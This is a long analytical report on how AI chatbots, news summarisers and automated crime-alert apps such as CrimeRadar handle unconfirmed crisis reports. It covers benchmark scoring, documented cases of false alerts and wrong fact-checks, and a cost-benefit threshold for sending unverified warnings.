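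The simplest remedy is to state when the text was written, but one time is often not enough. In CrisisFACTS, systems report the earliest time they detected each fact, which suits a timeline of the disaster. Someone deciding whether to leave a building also needs to know when the system last checked for new reports. If an assistant writes "as of 14:20" but has only read posts from before 14:08, its information looks more current than it is. A headline could also expire after a fixed period unless the system has checked the feed again.

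Changes of tense make this worse. "Witnesses reported gunfire at 14:05" will still be true the next day, but "Gunman in shopping centre" appears to describe the present whenever somebody reads it. Peters and Chin-Yee found that science summaries shifted from past to present tense. The same shift would do more harm in a crisis, where a statement can become false within an hour.

### What the benchmarks reward

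Developers tend to improve whatever their tests measure, so it matters whether the main tests of crisis summaries reward keeping doubt. One such test, CrisisFACTS, was part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual research competition sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. McCreadie and Buntain (2023) explain in *CrisisFACTS* that it was meant for emergency responders, who need to catch up on damage, casualties and new threats at the start of a shift. They also recognise that officials lack the staff and tools to verify what people post.

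According to *Processing Social Media Messages in Mass Emergency* (2014), an earlier TREC competition on summarising news events as they unfolded penalised systems for delivering information late or repeating it. A system that waited for the police to confirm a report could therefore lose marks.

*CrisisFACTS 2023* (Buntain, Horne and colleagues, 2023) describes the second and final edition of CrisisFACTS, in which 11 teams submitted 27 sets of daily summaries drawn from social media and news. Assessors read the most important items from all the teams, with near-duplicates merged, and gave passages one of four labels. Useful facts scored 1, redundant facts 0.5, and poor or lagged facts 0. A poor fact was confusing or lacked a critical detail, and a lagged fact had already appeared in an earlier day's summary. Each system received two marks, the average score of its own items and its share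 of all the worthwhile facts the assessors had found.

Assessors had no label for a false or unconfirmed claim. An assessor who knew there had been no second gunman could leave the claim unmarked, which also scored 0, but the instructions did not include fact-checking. An assessor who marked it as useful gave the system a full point, and the system could gain another the next day for reporting that there had been no second gunman. A more careful version of the first report would have earned no extra credit, and an assessor who thought it lacked a critical detail might have marked it as poor.

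The list of worthwhile facts came from the competing systems' own summaries, so a false claim that several of them repeated could become part of the standard for judging them. Abstractive systems generally scored higher than extractive ones. They may well have written clearer summaries, but the scoring could not show whether they had dropped hedges in doing so.

*CrisisLTLSum* (2022), a benchmark based on timelines of local emergencies, asks people to judge whether summaries are accurate. Its instructions define an accurate summary as one that adds nothing to the timeline, does not mix up its information and is not generally misleading. A judge could therefore mark a system down for turning "possible gas leak" into "gas leak". But a summary that faithfully repeats a false report from the timeline still counts as accurate, so the test cannot detect errors that were already there.

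SoMe comes closer to testing for inherited errors. Its summarising task covers 154 popular events. The team compared each summary with a reference answer that a model had written using web search and people had then corrected. A system should lose marks for repeating a rumour that the reference contradicts. The best of the 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 44.87 out of 100, though newer models may well do better. The scoring covers accuracy and completeness but gives no separate credit for expressing the right amount of doubt. It also does not test whether a summary written in the first hour was suitably cautious about something nobody could yet have known.

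Douglas and colleagues include uncertainty in the report, but their evaluation measures how much the ratings vary and how similar the reports are to one another. A system could do well on both measures while marking the wrong posts as uncertain.

*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) describes a scoring method that does reward doubt, using a checklist to evaluate summaries. Six of the questions are about certainty, including whether the summary leaves out words such as "may", presents speculation as fact or fails to attribute claims as the source did. These questions would catch a system that turned the woman's post into a report of a definite shooting, but not one that faithfully summarised the curator's post, because the curator had already removed the doubt. To detect that, an evaluator would have to compare the summary with the woman's original post.

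## AI services that send out alerts on their own

A curator's warnings appear on the phones of people who were not looking for them. Services that publish headlines or push alerts automatically work in much the same way. Software was reacting to false alerts without human help well before chatbots existed.

### A false post and the stock market

On 23 April 2013, hackers posted a false report about the White House on the Associated Press's Twitter account. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1% within minutes. The AP and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered almost as quickly. Many traders blamed programs that scan news feeds and sell shares before anyone has read the post. People were selling too, and it is hard to say how much the programs and the people each contributed to the fall.

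Any program that sold because of the post acted on its error. Preferring established sources would not have helped, because the post came from one. The denial worked quickly because traders watch the same news and prices all day, unlike most people who get a phone alert. People who sold near the bottom still did not get their money back.

### Grok's missile strike

According to Mashable's *Elon Musk's X pushed a fake headline about Iran attacking Israel* (2024), Twitter set up a team of editors in 2020 to explain why topics were trending, and brought in the AP and Reuters to help a year later. Musk laid off the editors after he bought the company. On 4 April 2024, X began rolling out a new Explore page, on which Grok wrote a headline and summary for each trending story. That same day, the page carried the false headline "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles".

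Mashable found many accounts with paid blue checks posting identical text about an attack, alongside an unverified video of explosions. France 24's *Musk's X publishes fake news headline on Iran-Israel* (2024) also traces the story to verified users who were spamming it. X's software seems to have treated this burst of posts as a sign of a real event, and Grok then wrote a summary of it. Mashable's headline says Grok made the story up, but the article describes Grok repeating a false claim from users' posts.

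The story was plausible because Israel had bombed Iran's embassy in Syria earlier that week and many people expected retaliation. Nine days later, Iran did fire missiles and drones at Israel. A plausibility check, like the one Douglas and colleagues tried on earthquake posts, might well have let the story through. A check for copied text would have been more likely to stop it, because the same message had been pasted many times.

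The headline also appeared in the sidebar of X's main page, so people could see it without searching for news. Mashable estimates that hundreds of millions of people see that sidebar every day, but only X could know how many saw the headline. Grok's summaries carried a small-print warning that Grok could make mistakes. Mashable does not report when X withdrew the story, or whether X told anyone who had seen it that it was false.

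### Apple's news summaries

Apple's system introduced errors into accurate material. Owners of its newest iPhones could choose to have groups of notifications condensed into a line or two. In December 2024, some BBC readers received a summary falsely stating that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) described a second case on his blog, in which a small change of meaning turned a New York Times headline about an international arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested".

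Apple displayed the summaries beside the news organisation's logo, so readers had good reason to think the BBC had reported the suicide attempt. Willison believed that a small model on each phone wrote the text. If so, the BBC could not see the summaries its readers received, and Apple had no single false headline to take down.

BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* (2025) describes how slowly Apple withdrew its AI news summaries. The BBC complained in December, and in January Apple promised an update that would make clearer when AI had written a summary. After further criticism, Apple switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps. Apple told Silicon Republic (2025) that the feature was "temporarily unavailable". Switching it off prevented further errors but did not correct the earlier ones for people who had already read them.

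### Citizen

Citizen, an American app that warns people about nearby crimes and fires, used to rely on human analysts. In WRTV's *The Citizen app sends crime alerts to your phone*, a company representative said the analysts listened to incoming information, checked sources such as Twitter and posted quickly. A local councillor objected that anyone can call 911 and report something that did not happen. The app could therefore pick up false reports even before it used AI to write alerts.

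Human control did not prevent a major error by the crime app Citizen in 2021. According to Law Officer's *The Citizen crime app frames an innocent man*, Citizen's chief executive pushed the company to offer $30,000 for information about who started a Los Angeles wildfire. Citizen then named an innocent man as the arsonist and notified more than 800,000 users.

In August 2025, 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review* reported that Citizen's AI was writing and sending alerts before any employee had seen them. Three people described the practice. In one case, the system introduced an error by changing "motor vehicle accident" to "murder vehicle accident". Alerts also included gory details, names and licence plates. Staff could add context or remove private details only after the first version had reached people's phones.

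### Misheard police radio

CrimeRadar, an app from a company called Scoopz, depends even more on automation. It monitors the public radio traffic of American police, fire and ambulance crews, converts the speech to text, summarises it with a model and sends out alerts based on the summaries. Users can also listen to the original audio, according to the app's App Store description. CrimeRadar had more than two million users by the end of 2025, according to The Shib Daily's *AI Crime App CrimeRadar Sparks Panic With False Alerts, Company Issues Apology* (2025). In December 2025, the company apologised to BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, for "serious transcription issues" that had led it to spread false information.

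Police in Bend, Oregon, explained one such error to a local news outlet, and Tangermann's *AI Is Mangling Police Radio Chatter, Posting It Online as Ridiculous Misinformation* recounts that outlet's report. CrimeRadar explained another error, in Streetsboro, to News 5 Cleveland. The company also issued a statement apologising for a false alert about a school in Mt. Vernon. The Lawrence County Sheriff's Office (2026) published the statement, and Audacy's *AI system erroneously sends school shooter message terrifying parents and kids* quotes more of it. Hoffman (2026) reports the case in Orange in *Local police chiefs weigh in on pitfalls, benefits of AI scanner apps*, which also ran in the Athol Daily News.

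| Place and date | Words on the radio | Words in the app | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bend, Oregon, late 2025 | "Shop with a Cop" | "shot with a cop" | Police denied it publicly |
| Streetsboro, Ohio, 9 December 2025 | "fire alarm" | "firearm" | The app deleted it the next day |
| Mt. Vernon, Missouri, 10 April 2026 | "show me out at" | "shooting at" | The app corrected it after users objected |
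| Orange, Massachusetts, 27 April 2026 | A person's name | "shooter at Town Hall" | It apparently expired after two weeks |

"Shop with a Cop" is a charity event at which officers take children to buy toys. In Mt. Vernon, the false alert concerned an elementary school with about 320 pupils, and the district started following its plan for responding to a shooting. In Orange, somebody posted the report on social media, a dispatcher in the next town saw it, and her police chief called his colleague to ask about the attack.

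These are all introduced errors, because nobody on the radio had reported a shooting, so they do not show that AI systems pass on rumours. Laura Haas, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told the Athol Daily News that developers have less recorded speech than text to train their models on, and that emergency radio adds coded language and poor sound. In at least some cases, a person can still hear the words correctly. The newspaper describes the Bend recording as murky but clear enough to make out the right words.

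In Streetsboro, the app received two calls about the same incident and published two posts, one about a fire alarm at the school and one about gunfire there. Even without better speech recognition, grouping the posts before publishing would have exposed the contradiction, and someone could have listened again. The false post stayed up until the next day.

Local news provides a biased sample of such mistakes, because a false report of a shooting makes the news but people are unlikely to notice if the app describes a real shooting as something harmless. The reported cases therefore cannot establish the app's error rate or show that it is usually wrong. In July 2026 it gave a fairly accurate account of a disturbance at a shop in Greenfield, Massachusetts, although it put the time at 6:32 p.m. instead of 9:32 p.m., an error that would fit a clock set to Pacific time.

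Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms, because real shootings are rare. Suppose one radio message in 10,000 reports a real shooting, and the app recognises all of these but also mistakes one in 10,000 of the other messages for a shooting. About half of its shooting alerts would be false, even though it handled 99.99% of messages correctly.

Besides making transcription errors, these services may get an event's location wrong. In late 2025, CrimeRadar falsely reported that a 17-year-old had been shot in the centre of Columbia, Missouri. Moyer's *Columbia Police Department warns of AI dangers following false shooting report* relays the police explanation that the app had used radio traffic from other counties. KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting* adds that one of them, "Genevieve County", does not exist in Missouri, though Ste. Genevieve County does.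 If there was a shooting in one of those counties, the app could have made a true report false by changing its location. The app sent the alert in the morning, and the police chief issued a news release that night.

The app sent an alert saying that a firefighter had gone to hospital, although no firefighter had been hurt that day. A spokesperson for the Boulder fire service in Colorado said the app had misheard the radio, then summarised it wrongly and added an assumption.

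### Exercises, old posts and hoaxes

Inherited errors are harder to distinguish from introduced ones when the speakers are simulating an emergency. Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents* (2026) describes a 30 January alert about a commercial fire in Frederick that firefighters had been simulating over the radio. In July, *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts* (Leh, 2026) reported a similar mistake in Texas, where an alert about an officer shooting came from a training exercise.

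The crews in Frederick had been talking about a fire, so in one sense the false statement was already in the feed, though they were not trying to inform anyone. If they had said on air that it was an exercise, the app introduced the error by leaving that out. If they had said so only before switching on their radios, a human listener might have made the same mistake.

In the autumn of 2025, an alert on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, warned of an active shooter at a federal building in Boulder, and worried residents rang the police. Nextdoor gets such alerts from a company called Samdesk, whose AI had picked up an old online post, according to a police spokesperson. If the post was false when written, Samdesk's system inherited the error. If it accurately described an earlier incident, the system introduced the error by presenting old news as current.

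An alert service can also repeat a hoax that has passed through an official channel. Diaz (2026) reports in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* that callers are using synthetic voices and sound effects to make fake emergencies more believable. A dispatcher who believes such a call will radio officers to respond. An app could then transcribe the radio message correctly and still warn the neighbourhood about a gunman who does not exist. Matching alerts from several apps monitoring the same channel would not be independent confirmation, because they would all depend on the same caller.

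Something like this may already have happened. *CrimeRadar Hit with Legal Threat Over False Sex Crime Label*, a news digest by Wu, mentions an AI-generated school threat that spread on social media and led CrimeRadar to warn of a possible device. The digest gives few details, so the Grok headline remains the best-documented case in this report of an AI service picking up a rumour and sending it out.

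### After the alert

CrimeRadar automatically removes a report if enough users mark it as wrong, and it may amend or remove one if a police or fire department complains. It also sends some sensitive incidents, such as those involving children, to a human reviewer. The "Shooter at Town Hall" report did not meet its criteria for human review, and the company says it received no complaint about the report. Most people who receive an alert about a distant town hall cannot see the building to check whether the alert is wrong.

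Nextdoor and CrimeRadar delete reports they know to be wrong. As the Boulder police spokesperson pointed out, people cannot tell from a deletion whether the incident happened. Someone who reads an alert and later finds it gone might conclude that police have made an arrest.

A disclaimer does not solve this. CrimeRadar tells users who open an alert, in a disclaimer above the summary, that the text is AI-generated and unofficial. People who read only the notification may miss it. The disclaimer also appears on every summary, so, like a blanket "unconfirmed", it does not help readers tell reliable summaries from unreliable ones.

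Two weeks can be a long time for an alert to stay online when it appears to accuse someone. A man in Park Rapids, Minnesota, says he was telling a relative's child to get out of the water at a park on 28 May 2026. CrimeRadar labelled the resulting police call a sex crime. Ground News' *Minnesota man accuses AI crime app of defamation* (2026) summarises local reports that he complained to the state attorney general and demanded that the company remove the alert within 72 hours. Police filed no charges, according to Ground News' *Case involving Park Rapids man shows dangers of AI crime apps* (2026). The man had accused the company of defamation and threatened to sue, but in mid-June he was still looking for a lawyer and had not filed a lawsuit.

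Nextdoor has added checks for alerts about mass shootings and wildfires, and it lets local agencies flag or correct mistakes on a map. Some emergency services have instead restricted which radio messages apps can receive. The fire district in Frederick planned to move its exercises to a channel that the public cannot receive, and Wu's digest lists a county that has encrypted all its emergency radio. Encryption stops the apps from getting messages wrong, but it also prevents journalists and residents from listening. People would then depend more on official announcements, but in Monterrey a lack of reliable ones helped create the demand for curators.

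### When an unverified warning is worth sending

None of this means that a service should wait until it is certain. The decision depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that the alert is true, C the harm done by a false alert, and L the harm that a true one prevents. Sending the alert does more good than harm, on average, if

p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

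If a true warning prevents nine times as much harm as a false one causes, C / (C + L) is 1/10. The service should then send any alert with more than a 10% chance of being true, even though most alerts just above that threshold will be false.

| L compared with C | Send if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| 1/99 as large | 99% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 3 times as large | 25% |
| 9 times as large | 10% |
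| 99 times as large | 1% |

In the earlier calculation, a single report raised the probability of an attack from 10% to 25%. Suppose a true alert prevents nine times as much harm (L) as a false one causes (C). Of a hundred such alerts, the 25 true ones would prevent 225 units of harm and the 75 false ones would cause 75. The woman in the shopping centre was therefore right to post, and a curator could be right to pass her warning on to people in the building. By the same reasoning, it made sense to leave Port Jervis before anyone had checked the dam.

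The rule justifies sending the warning, but not presenting it as fact, since "One person reports a possible shooting" still gives people a reason to leave. The rule also doesn't justify sending the alert to everyone. People inside the shopping centre can escape, so L is large for them. For someone across town, a true alert prevents little harm, while a false one may lead her to drive towards the scene to find a relative. Much of a curator's audience is probably that far away. A phone app that knows where its users are can limit the alert to people nearby, provided it gets the location of the incident right.

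Apple's summaries are at the other end of the table, because an accurate one saved the reader only the few seconds it takes to open the notification and read the original headline. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders told the BBC that the feature should stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. That standard would be far too strict for warnings of gunfire, since it would also stop true ones, but it is close to what the rule implies for a small convenience.

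The formula also omits the option of checking an alert before sending it, which matters a great deal for police radio. For the 25% alert, with C equal to 1 and L equal to 9, sending it at once gives an average benefit of 2.25 − 0.75 = 1.5. A check that removed every false alert would raise this to 2.25, minus any benefit lost through the delay. Checking would therefore be better unless the delay reduced the warning's value by more than a third.

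Listening to a short radio clip takes perhaps a minute, a delay that would be worthwhile for most incidents. A person could have caught the "Shop with a Cop" error from the recording that the app already had. But listening again would not reveal a hoax call or a frightened witness's mistake, because the alert would match the recording. A service can often check for errors it introduced within its own system, but checking for inherited errors usually requires information from the scene, which may take hours to arrive.

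### The cost of repeated false alarms

A false alert can also do harm later if it makes people ignore a true warning. Suppose each false alarm causes 5% of recipients to stop paying attention, and each of them then misses five true warnings in later years, worth 9 each. The average loss is 0.05 × 5 × 9 = 2.25 per recipient. Adding this to the immediate harm of 1 raises C to 3.25 and the threshold to 3.25 / 12.25, or about 27%, so the alert with a 25% chance of being true no longer qualifies.

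These numbers are invented, and the true loss of attention could be smaller or larger. It probably depends on how the service handles its mistakes. People may forgive a warning clearly marked as a single unconfirmed report, especially if a second message explains what happened. They have less reason to forgive an alert that states "Shooter at Town Hall" as fact and then disappears without explanation.

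False alarms also affect the company and the public differently. CrimeRadar can lose users and damage its reputation, but the school has to deal with frightened children, and the police have to answer the calls. A dispatch supervisor in Greenfield told the Athol Daily News that calls from people checking an app's reports can keep her staff from emergencies. A company that leaves those public harms out of C will set its threshold too low, even if it estimates every probability correctly.

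## How AI assistants answer questions during wars and attacks

CrimeRadar's alerts reach people who did not ask for them, whereas someone who asks an AI assistant about an attack has usually seen a report already and wants to know whether to believe it. On X, people can ask Grok directly under the post. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and to Perplexity, a search assistant, between February and September 2025. According to the news site Indicator, "@grok is this true" was the most common message Grok received in its first six months on the platform.

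If an assistant confirms a false rumour, it may convince someone who doubted the rumour enough to ask. If it denies a true warning, someone about to leave a building may stay. People seem to act on these answers, or at least to believe them. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that wrong or inconclusive AI fact-checks also change people's trust in news.

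### Hundreds of answers about one fake airport

In June 2025, soon after Israel and Iran began exchanging strikes, an account on X posted a video of a wrecked airport and said it was Ben Gurion Airport, near Tel Aviv. The video was AI-generated, but it drew more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it insisted it was real and challenged people to check with Grok. When he tagged Grok himself, its reply contradicted him. Other users kept asking, tagging Grok 353 times under the video, and it replied 312 times.

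DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, compared the replies in *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, published that month. Before a Community Note appeared under the video, 31% of the replies confirmed that it showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Another 3% accepted the damage but placed it at a different airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. Some replies attributed it to a real Houthi missile attack on Ben Gurion in May. Others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and cited text that was not in the video.

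The confirmations were inherited errors, while the wrong cities and imaginary writing were introduced. Asking again was a weak safeguard. If each reply had an independent 31% chance of confirming the damage, someone who asked three times would have about a two-thirds chance of getting at least one confirmation (1 − 0.69³ ≈ 0.67). People on both sides of an argument could therefore find a reply to quote.

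The researchers picked this video because it had spread widely, so the 31% is not Grok's general error rate. Their wider collection covered about 450,000 posts Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish between 12 and 15 June. A classification process using GPT-4.1 flagged nearly 130,000 as related to the conflict, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation or verification. The researchers did not assess all 130,000 for accuracy, but the figure shows how much people relied on Grok to check war news.

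AI assistants sometimes cited accurate news in support of false answers. When users asked about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok repeatedly treated it as real and cited reports from CBS News, CNN and Newsweek. Those reports were factual but did not show that the video was genuine.

Grok did much better with one rumour about a person. On 13 June a post claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. Its author had posted the same claim earlier as an April Fool's joke, but this time it got more than four million views. DFRLab examined over 170 of Grok's replies and found that Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim.

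Grok's answer about Qaani was sensible, and more cautious than many curators would have been. It would have been more helpful if it had mentioned that the same author had posted the claim as a joke. DFRLab does not explain why Grok was consistent here but inconsistent about the airport. One possible reason is that Grok could search for reports about Qaani and find no confirmation, whereas the airport question required it to judge pictures.

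### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. That day, a missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed 160 children and five staff members. Footage of the school spread on X, and users asked Grok where it came from. ASL19's March 2026 review, *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, reports that Grok attributed the videos to a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. Grok also said that photographs of the victims' freshly dug graves were taken in Jakarta, Indonesia, though at other times it explained them differently.

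These answers wrongly dismissed evidence that the attack had happened. They would have been persuasive, because people often post old footage as new during a war, and Grok named a real school attack as the source.

The language of a question also affected the answer. When asked in English about an AI-generated video of missiles raining down, Grok described it as real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date. When asked in Arabic, it said the video came from Gaza and had nothing to do with Iran. Both answers were wrong. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told ASL19 that Grok guesses what a picture shows partly from the words of the question. He recommended asking it to describe what is visible or read any text, and avoiding questions such as "Is this real?"

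AI assistants could make mistakes even when reading text. The ASL19 cases in the table come from the March review. The others come from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity that published the results of a longer trial in August 2026.

| What people posted or asked about | What the assistant answered | Kind of error | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral | Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro: it was real | Inherited | Full Fact |
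| A scene from an Egyptian television series | ChatGPT: a real Israeli soldier knocked down by artillery | Inherited | Full Fact |
| An AI-generated missile with a message about "Epstein Island" | Grok: the message was "Death to Israel" | Introduced | ASL19 |
| Old footage from Gaza, presented as damage in Israel | Grok: recent footage from Tehran | Introduced | ASL19 |
| A fire near Glasgow Central Station | ChatGPT: a 2024 fire on a named street in Tel Aviv | Introduced | Full Fact |
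| Real footage of a 2020 market fire, with a false caption | Gemini 3.1 Pro: AI-generated | False rejection of the footage, though not of the caption | Full Fact |
| Whether Keir Starmer had banned New York's mayor from Britain | Grok: no, but Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor | False rejection | Full Fact |

The labels for the first two rows assume that the posts presented the pictures as real, which they almost certainly did. The market fire is an awkward case because Gemini was right to reject the post but gave the wrong reason. Anyone who believed Gemini would have wrongly concluded that the fire never happened.

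Full Fact's reporters ran their trial as part of their normal work from February. Just before publishing each fact-check, they asked Grok, ChatGPT and several versions of Gemini a neutral question about the claim, then asked again after publication. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. One error in this count can involve several models. In 16 of the 33 pre-publication errors, at least one model treated a fabricated or staged picture or video as real. In ten others, models got the place, date or occasion of a picture wrong.

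These numbers do not give an error rate, because Full Fact does not report how many questions it asked. It also asked about claims it was already checking, most of them false, so the models had few chances to wrongly reject a true one. The small number of false rejections on the list therefore does not show that such errors are rare.

The companies objected to the method. OpenAI said the test used a connection meant for software developers, not the ChatGPT that most people use, and that sending links to social media posts instead of the pictures affected the results. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it tried them. But Google tried them after Full Fact had contacted it about the results. By then, fact-checks would have been available to search, which they would not have been for someone asking in the first hour.

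ASL19, the Iranian-focused group that also produced the March review, later found cases where Grok was right. Its *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counts 560 mentions of the group's fact-checking service, Factnameh, in Grok's replies up to the ceasefire on 8 April. The replies were in 17 languages, and some correctly identified the footage from Minab, so Grok gave both right and wrong answers about the same school. The two analyses cannot be combined into an accuracy score, because the March review selected failures and the later one selected replies that mentioned a fact-checker.

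### Agreement with fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues come closer to an overall measure. Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one called a claim true and the other called it false. On the remaining third, they differed less sharply.

The team then compared the bots' ratings of a sample of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so the bots' disagreement rates can't be read as error rates. The difference between bots and people was statistically significant but no more than ten percentage points.

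Versions of Grok accessed through the developer connection agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed among themselves. This is relevant to OpenAI's complaint about Full Fact because it shows that testing through that connection can give different results from the public product, although in Grok's case the results were better.

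Most of the requests concerned politics, economics and current events, so the figures may not apply to emergencies. They are also averages, and a person deciding whether to leave a building may ask only once. Indicator's *Who gets grokked the most* notes research suggesting that Grok is right more often than wrong across many posts, but strongly advises against trusting a single answer about pictures of conflict or a fast-moving story.

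### 2,100 questions about the day's news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most systematic test of how assistants handle recent events, run from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash turned new articles from six BBC services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish) into 25 multiple-choice questions per service, each with five options. The questions asked for concrete details, such as the city that would host peace talks or the number of prisoners moved from Syria to Iraq. Six chatbots with web search answered all 2,100 questions at the same time, so that none could benefit from later reporting.

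The team also wrote questions with a *false premise*, a mistake built into the question. For instance, an article about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe described the nine people who died. The altered question was who the six survivors were, and one of the answer options was the description of the dead. The correct choice was a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer".

| Chatbot | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct with a false premise | False premises noticed |
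|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The scores on ordinary questions are impressive, given that the best systems got about 60% when a broadly similar English-language test began in 2022. But the multiple-choice format makes the task easier. In a separate comparison on 6 April, the six chatbots scored 86.9% on multiple-choice questions and about 70% when they had to write the answers themselves. The second figure is a better guide to how they perform in ordinary conversation.

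Accuracy fell much further when questions contained a false premise. The four chatbots scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same four days, but GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time and usually gave an answer that fitted it. People often ask such questions unintentionally in a crisis. Someone who has read the curator's post is likely to ask where the second gunman is without first asking whether there is one.

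Claude's results suggest that the scoring gave too little credit for detecting false premises. Claude detected 78% of them but chose the right option only 46% of the time, sometimes identifying the mistake in its reasoning and then picking a wrong answer. In a chat, an answer that pointed out the mistake would still have warned the reader. Grok 4, by contrast, often chose the right option without pointing out anything wrong with the question. Each chatbot was tested on only 100 altered questions, all in English and all designed to mislead, so the results are better evidence that the weakness exists than of how often it affects real users.

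### Finding the wrong article

Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the 1,497 errors on the ordinary questions by cause. In 38.8% of the errors, the chatbot had found nothing useful. In another 32.7%, it had found a relevant source whose details differed from those in the BBC article. It had misread the right source in only 3.3%.

One question, based on a Hindi article, was about Indian sailors' share of the world's merchant seafarers. The article gave 7%, but the chatbots answered with the 10% to 12% given in English-language sources. Their error was to use figures from other sources to answer a question about the article, though those figures were not necessarily wrong.

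A similar mistake would be serious during an attack. Suppose a man asks how many people have been hurt at the railway station where his daughter works. The assistant finds an article about last year's attack at the same station and reports that everyone survived. The article is accurate, so this is an introduced error, and labelling the source as reliable would only make the wrong answer more convincing.

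Only 1.5% of the errors came from dropping a qualifier, such as presenting a proposed law as already in force. This does not show that chatbots usually preserve doubt, because the questions were about names, dates, places and figures, which gave the chatbots few chances to drop a qualifier.

Without search, the chatbots' accuracy on the US and Canadian questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. They still got 51% to 61% right from what they had learned in training and from guessing among five options. An assistant can therefore sound well informed about a new attack without having looked anything up.

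The chatbots also drew on different sources for the same questions. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none. This is partly because the BBC restricts automated copying of its site, and AI companies differ in how far they comply. For Arabic questions, GPT-4o-mini relied heavily on Al Jazeera. For Hindi questions, the chatbots as a group cited English Wikipedia more than any other source, and their accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other languages.

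Two people who ask different assistants about an attack may therefore read accounts based on different reporting. Matching answers are somewhat reassuring, but they are not necessarily independent corroboration, and the study did not trace the articles to their original sources.

### Why BBC articles do not test the first minutes

Each question takes one detail from a published BBC article and treats it as the correct answer. A reporter has already decided that the detail is established well enough to print. In the shopping-centre case, the correct answer at 14:20 to "Is there a second gunman?" was that nobody knew. The ordinary questions had no option for that, and a test that draws its answers from published facts could hardly have included one.

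The questions also normally stated what had happened and asked for a detail, so the chatbot did not have to decide whether the event was real. In the first minutes of an alarm, that decision is the main difficulty. There may be one frightened witness, several thousand copies of her post, and no article, in which case skill at finding the right article does not help.

Answering within a day is fast compared with earlier tests, but a rumour can do much of its harm sooner. The parents in Veracruz had gone to the schools within hours. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that the BBC is well indexed and that less prominent sources would probably be harder to use, and posts from witnesses are harder still.

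The false-premise questions most resemble a crisis, because the person asking already believes something false. But even for these questions, the correct account was available online. A better test would save everything available at 14:20, have each assistant answer the question using only that material, and check whether it made clear that there was one unconfirmed report. The test would also need to include alarms that turned out to be true, because otherwise an assistant that dismissed every alarm would appear careful.

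### When assistants deny real events

Early on 3 January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. Shortly before 9 a.m. in New York, after President Trump had announced the capture, WIRED asked the free versions of four assistants why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader.

WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports that ChatGPT answered a question about the invasion with "That didn't happen" and said Maduro was still in power. ChatGPT suggested that the user had been confused by sensational headlines or misinformation. Perplexity also rejected the premise and said any such claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Gemini gave a correct account with 15 sources. Claude first said it had no information about an invasion, then searched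 the web and summarised the morning's events correctly.

The evidence for these denials is good, although it comes from one test. WIRED published the wording of the answers, and Perplexity effectively confirmed its own failure by explaining it. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* and Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* repeat what WIRED found, so they don't independently corroborate it. WIRED also asked each assistant only one question, so the test can't show how many other people got the same denial that morning.

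WIRED called the result "expected behavior", because the training data for the version of ChatGPT it used ended in September 2024. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, disagreed. It reported in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) that ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly on 5 January. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so ChatGPT probably searched the second time but not the first. Perplexity's failure was similar. A spokesperson said its system had classified the question as "likely fraud" and passed it to a weaker model.

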